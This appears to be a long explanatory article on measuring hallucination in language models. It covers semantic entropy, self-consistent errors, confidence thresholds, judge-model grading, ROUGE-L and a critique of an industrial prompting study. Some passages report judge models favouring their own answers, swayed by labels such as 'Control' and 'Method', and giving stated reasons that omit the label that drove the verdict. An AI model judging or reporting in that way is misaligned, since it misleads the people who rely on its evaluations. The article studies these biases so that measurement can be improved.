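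A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is close to the average for the 14 open models tested. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could often correct their own errors. Models trained to reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot.

The 65% applies to errors that Tsui planted, mostly mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical reasoning that the models could correct. When Tsui presented real model errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Attributing a hallucination to someone else doesn't help if the model doesn't know the right fact.

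Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar experiment on reasoning problems. They took a wrong step from the model's own reasoning and repeated it in a message labelled as coming from the user, a software tool or a stored memory. The share of cases in which the model openly rejected the step rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 tests, each with 30 problems. But the final answers didn't become more accurate, because the models had often worked around the error without mentioning it. Counting acknowledged errors would therefore give the false impression that accuracy had improved greatly. Some of the increase may have come from repeating the step, which draws attention to it.

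Models don't always favor their own writing. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), mid-tier models decided whether to accept verified corrections to a draft. They accepted about 80% to 85% of the corrections, whether or not they had written the draft.

It is still easy to paste an answer into a new conversation and present it as somebody else's work. But every item in Tsui's test contained an error, so the test can't measure how often this would make a model reject a correct answer.

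### Agreement between repeated samples

Another approach, which Barkley and van der Merwe used with five samples, is to check whether repeated answers to the same question agree. A model that is guessing will often give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. They sample about ten answers and use a language model to group those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If a share $p_k$ of the samples falls in group $k$, a simple version of the semantic entropy is

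$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

In one of the paper's examples, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered correctly ("KRAS G12C") and sometimes incorrectly ("KRAS G12D"). If six of ten samples gave the first answer and four gave the second, the entropy would be 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True). Semantic entropy can raise false alarms when it groups answers too strictly. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, although the question only needed the year.

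Farquhar and colleagues target errors they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists no matter how one rewords the question. The meaning of a claim that a method "catches confabulations" therefore depends on which definition it uses.

### Errors that repeat every time

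Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If ten samples all repeat the same popular misconception, semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten gave the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They then measured how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions:

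| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from how the measure is defined. The drops in the other two rows are more informative because they show that the model's direct assessment also gets worse on the errors it repeats.

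Estimates of how often a model repeats the same hallucination across samples vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of a small model's hallucinations were identical in ten runs. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) required only that all samples have the same meaning, and found that between 39% and 99% of hallucinations met this looser condition, depending on the dataset. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, three extra samples all repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

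The problem may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many errors that stayed the same. Different models tend to repeat different errors, which is one reason to use a second model as a check. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error.

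A prompt can also turn varying errors into repeated ones. Suppose that with the baseline prompt, 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and 20 of those vary between samples. The test prompt includes the instruction "give the most widely accepted answer", and the model now repeats the same wrong answer across samples for 15 of those 20 questions. Checking whether samples agree would detect 5 errors instead of 20, an apparent reduction of 75%, even though 30 answers are still wrong. Setting the temperature to zero would hide even more errors, because nearly all the samples would agree.

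### Using self-assessment to decide when to answer

The best argument for self-assessment is that it takes only one extra request or a few extra samples, works on questions that have no answer key, and usually ranks answers better than chance. When the score is low, software can have the model decline to answer, run a search, or send the answer to a person. Zong and colleagues tested payoff prompts that used the model's stated confidence to help it decide when to answer.

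In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information a question required and rate their confidence in each item. Each model answered only if its average confidence was at least 90%. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the models answered 8.9% of all questions wrongly, compared with 13.1% under chain-of-thought prompting. Declining the same number of questions at random would have reduced wrong answers only to about 11.5%, so the self-assessment helped. But right answers also fell, from 86.9% to 78.6%, and about two thirds of the abstentions withheld a right answer. The method is worth using only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

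A confidence threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tuned a P(True) filter for the model Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, then applied it to questions people had typed into Google. On a score that penalized mistakes, the filter did worse than declining every question. A separately trained selector did better than the filter but still worse than declining everything.

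### Why good ranking doesn't measure a reduction

Şenol used the models' confidence to decide when to answer, but used the answer key to measure the drop in wrong answers. Using confidence for both would have been a mistake, because a prompt can shift all the confidence scores at once. Such a shift can leave the ranking of answers unchanged but move scores across a fixed cut-off, which changes any hallucination rate calculated from them.

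In the earlier calibration example, suppose a team counts every answer with confidence below 85% as hallucinated. With the baseline prompt it counts 50, although only 34 are wrong. The test prompt says "be certain of your facts", and the model gives the same 100 answers but states 8 points more confidence in each. The middle group moves from 80% to 88%, so the team now counts only 20. Measured hallucination has fallen by 60%, but 34 answers are still wrong and the ranking of answers by confidence is unchanged. The detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers the team counts as hallucinated, has fallen from 71% to 35%.

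The reverse can happen with a prompt that asks for humility. If the model gives fewer wrong answers but states lower confidence in all its answers, the measured hallucination rate can rise.

A model's stated confidence can still help measure whether a prompt reduces hallucination if people grade a random sample of the answers to each prompt. Prediction-powered inference can combine those grades with the confidence scores, which take the place of a judge model's verdicts. The better the scores predict which answers are right, the fewer answers people need to grade.

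## Grading by a judge model

A team can have a judge model read each answer and decide whether it contains a hallucination, instead of using the answering model's stated confidence. A judge can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few dozen, and many of the studies described so far used one. A judge's accuracy depends on its instructions, the evidence it receives and how the answers are written.

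### Marking one answer or choosing between two

In one set-up, the judge model is given a question and one answer, usually with a reference, and marks the answer as hallucinated or not. The measured hallucination rate is the share of answers it flags. In the other, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, which produces a win rate.

A win rate can't be converted into a hallucination rate. Suppose the baseline and test prompts produce equally truthful answers to 95 of 100 questions, and the judge picks the test prompt's answer for its style on 70% of those. On each of the other five questions, one answer contains a hallucination and the judge always picks the other. If the baseline prompt produced all five hallucinations, the test prompt wins 71.5% of the comparisons. If the test prompt produced all five, it still wins 66.5%, even though it increased hallucination.

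Grading is easiest when the judge only has to decide whether an answer matches a stored one. Ho, Huang and colleagues (*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, 2025) had eight models answer questions about supplied passages. Two of the researchers labelled 1,288 of the answers and compared their labels with the verdicts of three judge models. The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had an average correlation of 0.85 with the human labels. Exact matching had a correlation of only 0.22, partly because it rejects "93.5%" when the stored answer is "93.5". The judge did best on numbers and dates and worse on job titles, and rewording its instructions made little difference. For questions like these, a judge model with the stored answer is a reasonable substitute for a human grader.

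### One judge, two standards

Open questions with short reference answers are harder to grade, because a good answer often contains more than the reference. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues at the University of Helsinki took 300 questions from three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and had three small open models answer each one. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. The labels showed hallucinations in 44.7% of Llama 3 8B's answers, 38.0% of Gemma 2 9B's and 51.0% of Mistral 7B's. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, with a kappa of 0.81 between the two annotators.

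Seven judge models then graded the same answers under different instructions. The faithfulness instruction was to count any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support as a hallucination, and not to use outside knowledge. The correctness instruction was to count only contradictions and false details, not correct details missing from the reference.

In the table, kappa measures agreement with the first annotator, and each range covers the three answering models. The false-alarm and detection rates combine all 900 answers and come from the study's error counts. The arrows go from results with the faithfulness instruction to results with the correctness instruction.

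| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness | Kappa, correctness | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 | 76% → 15% | 99% → 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 | 51% → 12% | 96% → 84% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 | 34% → 13% | 88% → 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 17% → 11% | 89% → 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 | 36% → 10% | 85% → 66% |
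| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 | 56% → 19% | 88% → 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 | 43% → 5% | 73% → 35% |

Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers. It may have applied the instruction strictly, so the high count doesn't make it a bad judge. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently let most true additions pass even when instructed to flag them. That made it more accurate by the annotators' standard, but it could be a fault in a judge checking summaries of patients' notes. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for faithfulness, so we can't tell from their results which judge applied that standard better.

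The gain came from changing the standard rather than from lengthening the instructions. The correctness instruction in the table was also longer and included a decision tree, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini grade everything again with a short and a long version of each instruction. Its kappa over all the answers was 0.41 and 0.31 with the two faithfulness versions, and 0.71 and 0.74 with the two correctness versions. The short correctness version included the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

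A weak judge can miss hallucinations even when given a clear standard. All seven judges correctly graded six simple test cases under the correctness instruction, but Llama 3 8B then missed about two thirds of the real hallucinations. A team that tests a judge on only a few simple examples could easily overestimate its accuracy.

### When a prompt only makes answers shorter

Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether extra detail caused the false alarms. They took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without changing the remaining words. People who didn't know the judge's verdicts checked the results and rejected two. The average length of the other 138 answers fell from 48 words to 16.

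GPT-5-mini then graded both versions under the faithfulness instruction. It wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Deleting the extra text turned 45 false alarms into correct verdicts and caused only four new false alarms.

We can infer fairly safely that a prompt could produce the same effect just by making answers shorter. Suppose 40% of answers contain a hallucination with both prompts, and the judge catches 96% of those. If the test prompt removes true details and the false-alarm rate falls as it did in the experiment, the measured hallucination rate drops from 70% to 52%. That looks like a relative reduction of 25%, although just as many answers contain a hallucination as before. In practice, asking for brevity would probably also remove some false details, so part of such a drop could be real.

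Length affects the judges under the correctness instruction too. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Some of this gap may arise because long answers are harder for anyone to grade, since the two annotators also agreed slightly less on answers that had been cut off at the length limit. Either way, a team whose test prompt shortens answers can't assume that the judge's error rates stay the same.

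### Word-overlap scores

Before judge models became common, researchers often graded answers by counting the words they shared with a reference. Many still do. A widely used score, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $r$, the score is

$$\frac{2L}{n+r}.$$

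One Helsinki question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model gave a correct 19-word sentence that named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria. That sentence scores $2/(19+1)=0.10$, while the single word "Melbourne" would score 1. Researchers often treat anything below 0.3 as a hallucination, so they would count the correct sentence as one.

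False answers can score well. If the reference is "Security Management is the monthly magazine of ASIS International" and the answer replaces "Management" with "Today", eight of the nine words still match and the score is 0.89.

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, with labels from three people on 200 answers. Both flagged about 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged were sound, compared with 26% of those the judge flagged. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably have fewer false alarms on an ordinary sample. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, so a prompt that led a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing wrong would get no credit.

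The choice of grader can change which hallucination detectors look good. One detector flags answers to whose words the model assigned low probability. On one set of Mistral's answers, the detector's AUROC was 0.85 with ROUGE-L as the grader and 0.58 with the judge model. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score; dividing by the higher score gives 31%.

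Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE-L and the judge gave closer results for most detectors when the prompt included five example answers. They suggest that some of the apparent improvement came from answers matching the format of the references. A test prompt with examples could also reduce hallucination as measured by ROUGE-L by making answers match that format.

Tuning the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Valjakka and colleagues chose the cut-offs that best matched the human labels, then tested them on other answers. ROUGE-L's kappa was still only 0.35 to 0.47, and it missed about half of the hallucinated answers. The best cut-off was 0.03 for Mistral, which wrote longer answers, and 0.06 or 0.07 for the other two models. If two prompts produce answers of different lengths, one cut-off can't suit both.

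### Self-preference

A judge that chooses its own answer over another model's may be favouring itself, or its answer may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by using mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers software can check. Eleven judge models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing every pair in both orders.

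Models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, and they chose their own answers more often. Most of this preference was justified. When exactly one of the two answers was right and the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own, they were correct at least 95% of the time in mathematics and 81% to 89% of the time on facts and programming.

The judges did much worse on questions they had answered incorrectly. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this tendency.

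Both findings can hold for the same judge. Suppose exactly one answer is right on each of 100 questions, and the judge's own answer is right on 95 of them. If the judge prefers its own answer on all 95 and on four of the other five, it is correct in 96% of the cases where it prefers its own answer, but it misses 80% of its own errors. High overall accuracy in such comparisons is therefore weak evidence about the detection rate, which depends only on the wrong answers.

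The 86% and 73% could arise without a judge recognizing its own writing. A model that would give a wrong answer itself will probably accept that answer whichever model wrote it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating favouritism by comparing answers of similar quality. Two other models scored the answers, and the researchers treated scores within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale as equal. They measured how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer whichever answer came first, and subtracted how often it chose a comparable answer by another model.

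The difference ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own answers less often than comparable ones. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear bias. When the judges compared the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, the bias of the most affected models shrank by an average of 31.5%. These figures concern general quality on 100 everyday requests and rely on the two scoring models to identify equally good answers. They don't show how many hallucinations a judge would overlook.

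*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the consensus of three strong models as the standard. Qwen2.5 0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the consensus chose them, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. The consensus matched human choices on only 74 of 100 pairs, so a gap of two points is too small to mean much.

Style seems to explain part of the bias. When another model rewrote both answers in the same lively style, the gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The rewriting changed the content very little, according to the researchers' checks.

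In a comparison of two prompts, the same model usually writes both sets of answers. If that model is also the judge, as in the study that the next section examines, equal leniency toward both sets can hide a reduction in hallucination but can't create a false one. But a test prompt may change the style enough that the answers no longer resemble the judge's usual writing. The rewriting experiment suggests that the judge could then be less lenient toward them, which would make the test prompt look worse than it is.

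A reference answer probably helps here as well. Ho and colleagues found no self-preference when judges compared their own answers with a reference.

### Order, length and tone

A judge choosing between two answers may favour the first or the second because of its position. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped. The results of Yang and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the effect can be. If one of two equally good answers is picked at random, a judge that ignores the order should choose that answer in both orders about half the time. LongCat-Flash-Chat did so 43% of the time, but Llama 3.2 3B did so less than 1% of the time. Nearly all of Llama's choices must have changed with the order, unless many of its replies were unusable. A judge that marks one answer at a time doesn't have this problem.

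Length bias depends on the judge's task. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text added nothing. A judge looking for unsupported claims is likely to give longer answers lower scores, as GPT-5-mini did in the Helsinki experiment. A test prompt that shortens answers could therefore lower a general quality score and raise a faithfulness score without changing the number of false answers.

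Judges also react to expressions of doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took 2,000 answers that people had labelled right or wrong and added either hedges such as "I'm not sure" or confident phrases such as "I am confident that", without changing the factual content. The judges had reference answers. The table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that two judges marked as incorrect.

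| Judge and type of answer | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, right answers | 5% | 10% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong answers | 47% | 62% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B, right answers | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B, wrong answers | 68% | 74% | 76% |

The larger judge caught 68% of the wrong answers when no phrase was added and 76% when a hedge was added. GPT-4's true error rate was 15.6%. Adding hedges to all its answers would raise the measured error rate from 11.5% to 58% with the smaller judge, and from 15% to 19% with the larger one. A prompt that asks a model to express uncertainty could therefore look harmful even if it made no answer worse. The added phrases did not sway the study's human graders.

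Confident phrases made both judges slightly stricter, so this test doesn't support the worry that a confident tone raises judges' grades. The judges are old, and the effect was smaller in larger models, but a team testing a prompt that encourages hedging should still check its judge for this effect.

Citations could also mislead a judge that can't search. It has only its memory to tell a real reference from an invented one, so a convincing reference might make it accept a false claim. To measure this, a team could give the judge the same false claims with and without invented citations and compare its detection rates.

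### Errors that models share

A judge model without sources can check an answer only against what it learned in training. If it learned the same false claim as the answering model, it will accept the claim, however thorough the check is.

Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

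Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so random choice is a weak baseline. Open questions allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do. In the trivia experiment in the previous section, Llama 3.1 70B repeated fewer than a tenth of a Qwen model's consistent errors. The overlap between two models' errors therefore seems to vary a great deal with the type of question.

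Kim, Garg and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

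Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. The judge makes the same mistake on nine of these, so it accepts those nine and flags the other 21. It also rejects five right answers because its own answers to those questions are wrong. It flags $21+5=26$ answers in total, so the measured error rate is 26% instead of 30%. Now suppose a test prompt steers the model toward popular answers. The model still gets 30 wrong, but the judge shares 15 of the mistakes. If nothing else changes, the measured rate falls to 20%, an apparent reduction of 23%.

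Adding more judges doesn't necessarily fix this. If three judges each miss 20% of hallucinations, a majority vote misses only about 10% when their misses are independent, but still 20% when they all miss the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with another kind of automatic grader and found that they repeated nearly all of that grader's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. The paper counts departures from human ratings as errors, and it notes that unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the raters could explain some of them. Still, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

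### Unequal accuracy between the systems compared

These biases matter most when they affect one set of answers more than the other. This happened in the Helsinki results even with a strong judge and the right instruction. With the correctness instruction, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 9% of Gemma's sound answers but 27% of Mistral's. Mistral hallucinated 13 percentage points more often than Gemma according to the human labels, but 21 points more often according to GPT-5.4's verdicts.

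A medical study gives similar reason for caution, though its numbers are harder to interpret. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions, most of them about recovery after surgery. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each answer with a reference and rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). A clinician also rated the answers without knowing which version had written them.

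| Version | Judge's average | Clinician's average | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| With retrieved documents | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieved documents | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.81 |

The judge was clearly better at ranking the baseline's answers than the fine-tuned model's, but the fall in correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 doesn't show that its errors grew. Correlation also falls when ratings vary less, and the fine-tuned model's ratings were much less spread out. If we treat the figures as ordinary correlations, the judge and the clinician typically differed by about 0.7 points on the baseline's answers and 0.55 on the fine-tuned model's.

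On average, both the judge and the clinician scored all three modified versions about a point better than the baseline. The judge ranked the fine-tuned model slightly ahead of the version with retrieved documents and the clinician ranked it behind, but neither difference was statistically significant. A judge like this one is good enough to detect a large improvement but not to rank nearly equal systems.

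Even the large improvement has more than one possible cause. The baseline received only the question, while the other versions also received instructions, including on when to refuse. The baseline answered all 30 questions that had nothing to do with surgery, which probably raised its hallucination scores. Its answers were also about four to five times as long as the other versions'.

The correlation between Ho and colleagues' judge and the human labels also varied, from 0.72 for one answering model to 0.95 for another, even though the judge had an answer key. Like Fiedler's, all these comparisons are between models or versions of a model, so applying them to prompts is an inference.

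### Getting better verdicts from a judge

The easiest improvement is to tell the judge which standard to use, including whether an answer may contain true details that are missing from the reference. The instruction should also cover refusals and hedged claims, as a rubric for human raters should.

Giving the judge evidence, such as an answer key or pages from a search, makes it rely less on its own memory. This should help most with errors that the judge shares with the answering model. If the evidence is incomplete, the judge needs a third option, such as "can't tell", so that it doesn't have to count every unsupported claim as false.

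A judge from another model family is a sensible choice, but the gain may be modest. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' data, models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Sharing the same architecture added about 8 points in the set where the researchers could measure it.

People still need to grade a random sample of answers to each prompt, so that the corrections described earlier can use separate error rates for each. With the correctness instruction in the Helsinki results, the hallucination rate that GPT-5.4 measured for Gemma was within half a point of the human figure, because the judge's misses and false alarms almost cancelled out. A team that checked only those answers would have had no reason to suspect that the same judge overstated Mistral's rate by nearly 8 points.

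## One published study examined and redesigned

Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, compared five prompting methods at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. In a working system that interpreted building sensors and software incidents, they had seen a language model misread abbreviations, drop requirements from long requests and carry early mistakes into later parts of an answer. A judge model graded the methods and rated the best one above the baseline in all 100 runs.

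### Five methods, 100 runs each

| Method | What it does | Task | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the same question up to five times and stops when an answer closely matches the one before | Software project plan | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Splitting the task | Lists the facts needed, then writes the answer from the list | The same project plan | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| Specialised agents | Uses separate requests for cause, severity, repair and final report | Business software outage | 80% | 19% | 1% |
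| Equipment data | Adds descriptions and readings for each part | Cooling system blowing warm air | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Glossary | Defines 20 abbreviations | Air-handler fault | 77% | 22% | 1% |

Each method had one task, which stayed the same across all 100 of its runs. In each run, GPT-5-chat answered the task once with an ordinary prompt and once with the method. The same model then compared the two answers on accuracy, clarity and directness, and gave the method's answer a single verdict of Better, Same or Worse.

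After studying the results, Freeman and colleagues revised every method except the equipment data and ran all five 10 more times. They replaced the repetition method with self-criticism, in which the model names exactly three flaws in its draft and fixes them. Self-criticism, the equipment data, and the agent method, which now had a fifth agent to resolve contradictions, were each Better in all 10 runs. The revised splitting method was Better in 8 runs, and the glossary, now limited to relevant terms, was Better in 6.

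Ten runs give only imprecise estimates. The exact 95% interval is roughly 44% to 97% for 8 out of 10, 69% to 100% for 10 out of 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. The glossary's fall from 77% to 60% is therefore little evidence of a real decline. The splitting method's rise from 34% to 80% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gain could be much smaller than 46 points. The researchers also tested the revision on the project plan whose failures had led them to make it.

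The paper explains that rise by saying the first version did poorly because its second step received the extracted facts without the original request. But the prompt printed in the appendix includes the request. If the researchers ran that prompt, the main change was an instruction to use the request as a checklist.

### What "100% Better" establishes

For this one fault, GPT-5-chat very consistently preferred the answers written with the extra equipment data. That doesn't show how many hallucinations the data prevented, because nobody counted hallucinations under either prompt. The judge could have returned the same 100 verdicts if hallucinated answers had fallen from 100 to none, or if neither set had contained any and the new answers were clearer.

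The example that Freeman and colleagues quote looks more like the second case. With the raw data, the model wrote that an expansion valve was jammed, preventing proper refrigerant flow, and that the compressor was hot. With the added data, it wrote that the valve was stuck closed, starving the compressor of refrigerant and making it overheat. The second answer is more useful to a technician, but the first contains no obvious fabrication.

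The mixed rubric also makes the other results harder to interpret as evidence about hallucination. When the splitting method got a Worse verdict, the usual reason was that its plan left out tasks such as monitoring, documentation and security. The glossary's only Worse verdict went to an answer that spent too long on definitions. These are faults, but not hallucinations. The splitting method may have produced worse project plans without making the model invent anything.

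The judge was also poorly placed to check accuracy. Its prompt had fields for the task and each answer, but none for the correct diagnosis or the equipment data, so it couldn't check whether "stuck closed" came from the data or was made up. By contrast, the judge prompt in *Beyond Final Answers*, which also concerns industrial tasks, includes a reference answer.

Freeman and colleagues note that the judge may have rewarded length. Both prompts asked for a three-sentence diagnosis, which limits the difference in length, but the quoted sentences are much longer with the added data. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap judge models and none in the most capable ones, so the size of the effect would have to be measured in GPT-5-chat.

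They list three tests that could have settled the matter and state that they ran none of them:

- Supply the equipment data but cap the answer at the baseline's median length.
- Supply only the raw data but add a formatting template that makes the answer as long as the enriched one.
- Check whether the judge's accuracy scores follow the answer's length or the number of data fields it cites.

The last test would need a new judge prompt, because the printed one asks for a single overall verdict and no separate accuracy score.

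### A judge that could see the labels

Freeman and colleagues randomised the order of the two answers, a sensible precaution against a judge that favours one position. But the judge prompt in their appendix labels one answer "Control" and the other "Method". Unless the software also scrambled these labels, which the paper doesn't mention, the prompt always identified which answer was supposed to be the improvement.

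The repetition method happens to test whether this mattered, because its baseline and final answer are the first and a later response to exactly the same prompt. If the second answer matches the first, the method stops and the two are interchangeable, so a neutral judge should prefer each about equally often. If a match takes longer, the first answer is more likely to be an outlier, so repetition might have a modest real advantage. Yet the judge rated the final answer Better 75 times and Worse only 7 times.

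That advantage alone can't easily explain a preference of more than ten to one. The label is a plausible cause, though only a new experiment could confirm it. If a method that barely changes anything can score 75%, the 80% for specialised agents and 77% for the glossary are weak evidence that those methods helped. They received fewer Worse verdicts, but on different tasks, so the results aren't closely comparable.

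Other experiments show that labels can shift a judge's verdicts this much. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small judge models pairs of summaries that the same language model had written independently. When labels attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to an older kind of program, the share of verdicts favoring the first rose by 29 to 51 percentage points. The results with reversed labels were less clear, and the judges were much weaker than GPT-5-chat.

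*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as judges of sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Labelling a set "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its average score by about 0.4 points, regardless of its actual source. When the sets had no labels, the researchers found no overall self-preference among the eight judges that used the scale properly, after adjusting for quality and for how harshly each judge scored.

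A judge's explanation probably wouldn't reveal the problem. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labelled answers to factual questions as written in 2025 or 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. None of its stated reasons mentioned the date. The one-sentence reasons in the Trane study therefore can't rule out an effect of "Method".

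None of these experiments used the labels "Control" and "Method", so the size of the effect in the Trane study is unknown. Removing the labels would have no downside. GPT-5-chat wrote both answers, so self-preference is a smaller worry here than false beliefs that the writer and the judge share.

### The case that the gain is real

Even so, the equipment data probably did help. The raw record for the valve contained little more than its type and the word "jammed". The enriched record identified it as a thermostatic expansion valve that was stuck closed and included a superheat reading of 45°F, a sign that too little refrigerant was getting through. It also included the compressor's temperature and its normal maximum. A model with this information can name the parts correctly and explain the fault without guessing.

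A person also reviewed 20 of the 100 runs and agreed that the Better verdicts reflected more useful diagnoses and better identification of parts, but found the judge somewhat too tolerant of wordiness. The review is useful support for the verdicts, although all 20 runs concerned the same fault and the paper doesn't mention hiding which answer was which from the reviewer. Freeman and colleagues report no such review for the other methods.

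The size of the benefit for other faults is much less certain, because the enriched record nearly contained the answer. The question asked how the compressor's state related to the valve, and the valve's description included the sentence "Jammed closed state causes high superheat and compressor overheating." Copying a correct explanation is a good way to avoid hallucination, but a building's records won't usually contain a sentence that fits the fault so well.

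Freeman and colleagues claim no more than this. They write that better verdicts don't necessarily mean correct answers, call their results "directional signals" for their own setting, and recommend an independent judge and more varied tasks. Most of the problems described here are visible only because they printed their prompts in full.

### A redesigned test

A team testing whether equipment data reduces hallucination in fault diagnosis first needs a large set of faults with known causes. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026) lists several labelled collections, including one with five types of chiller fault at four severity levels and another with 12 classes of air-handler fault. *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* (2025) describes labelled examples such as a damper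 stuck 20% open and a programming error that makes a system heat and cool at the same time.

The set should include fault-free equipment to test fabrication directly, since any fault a model reports there is made up. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture* lists one experiment in which GPT-3.5 reported a fault in about 13% of fault-free cases.

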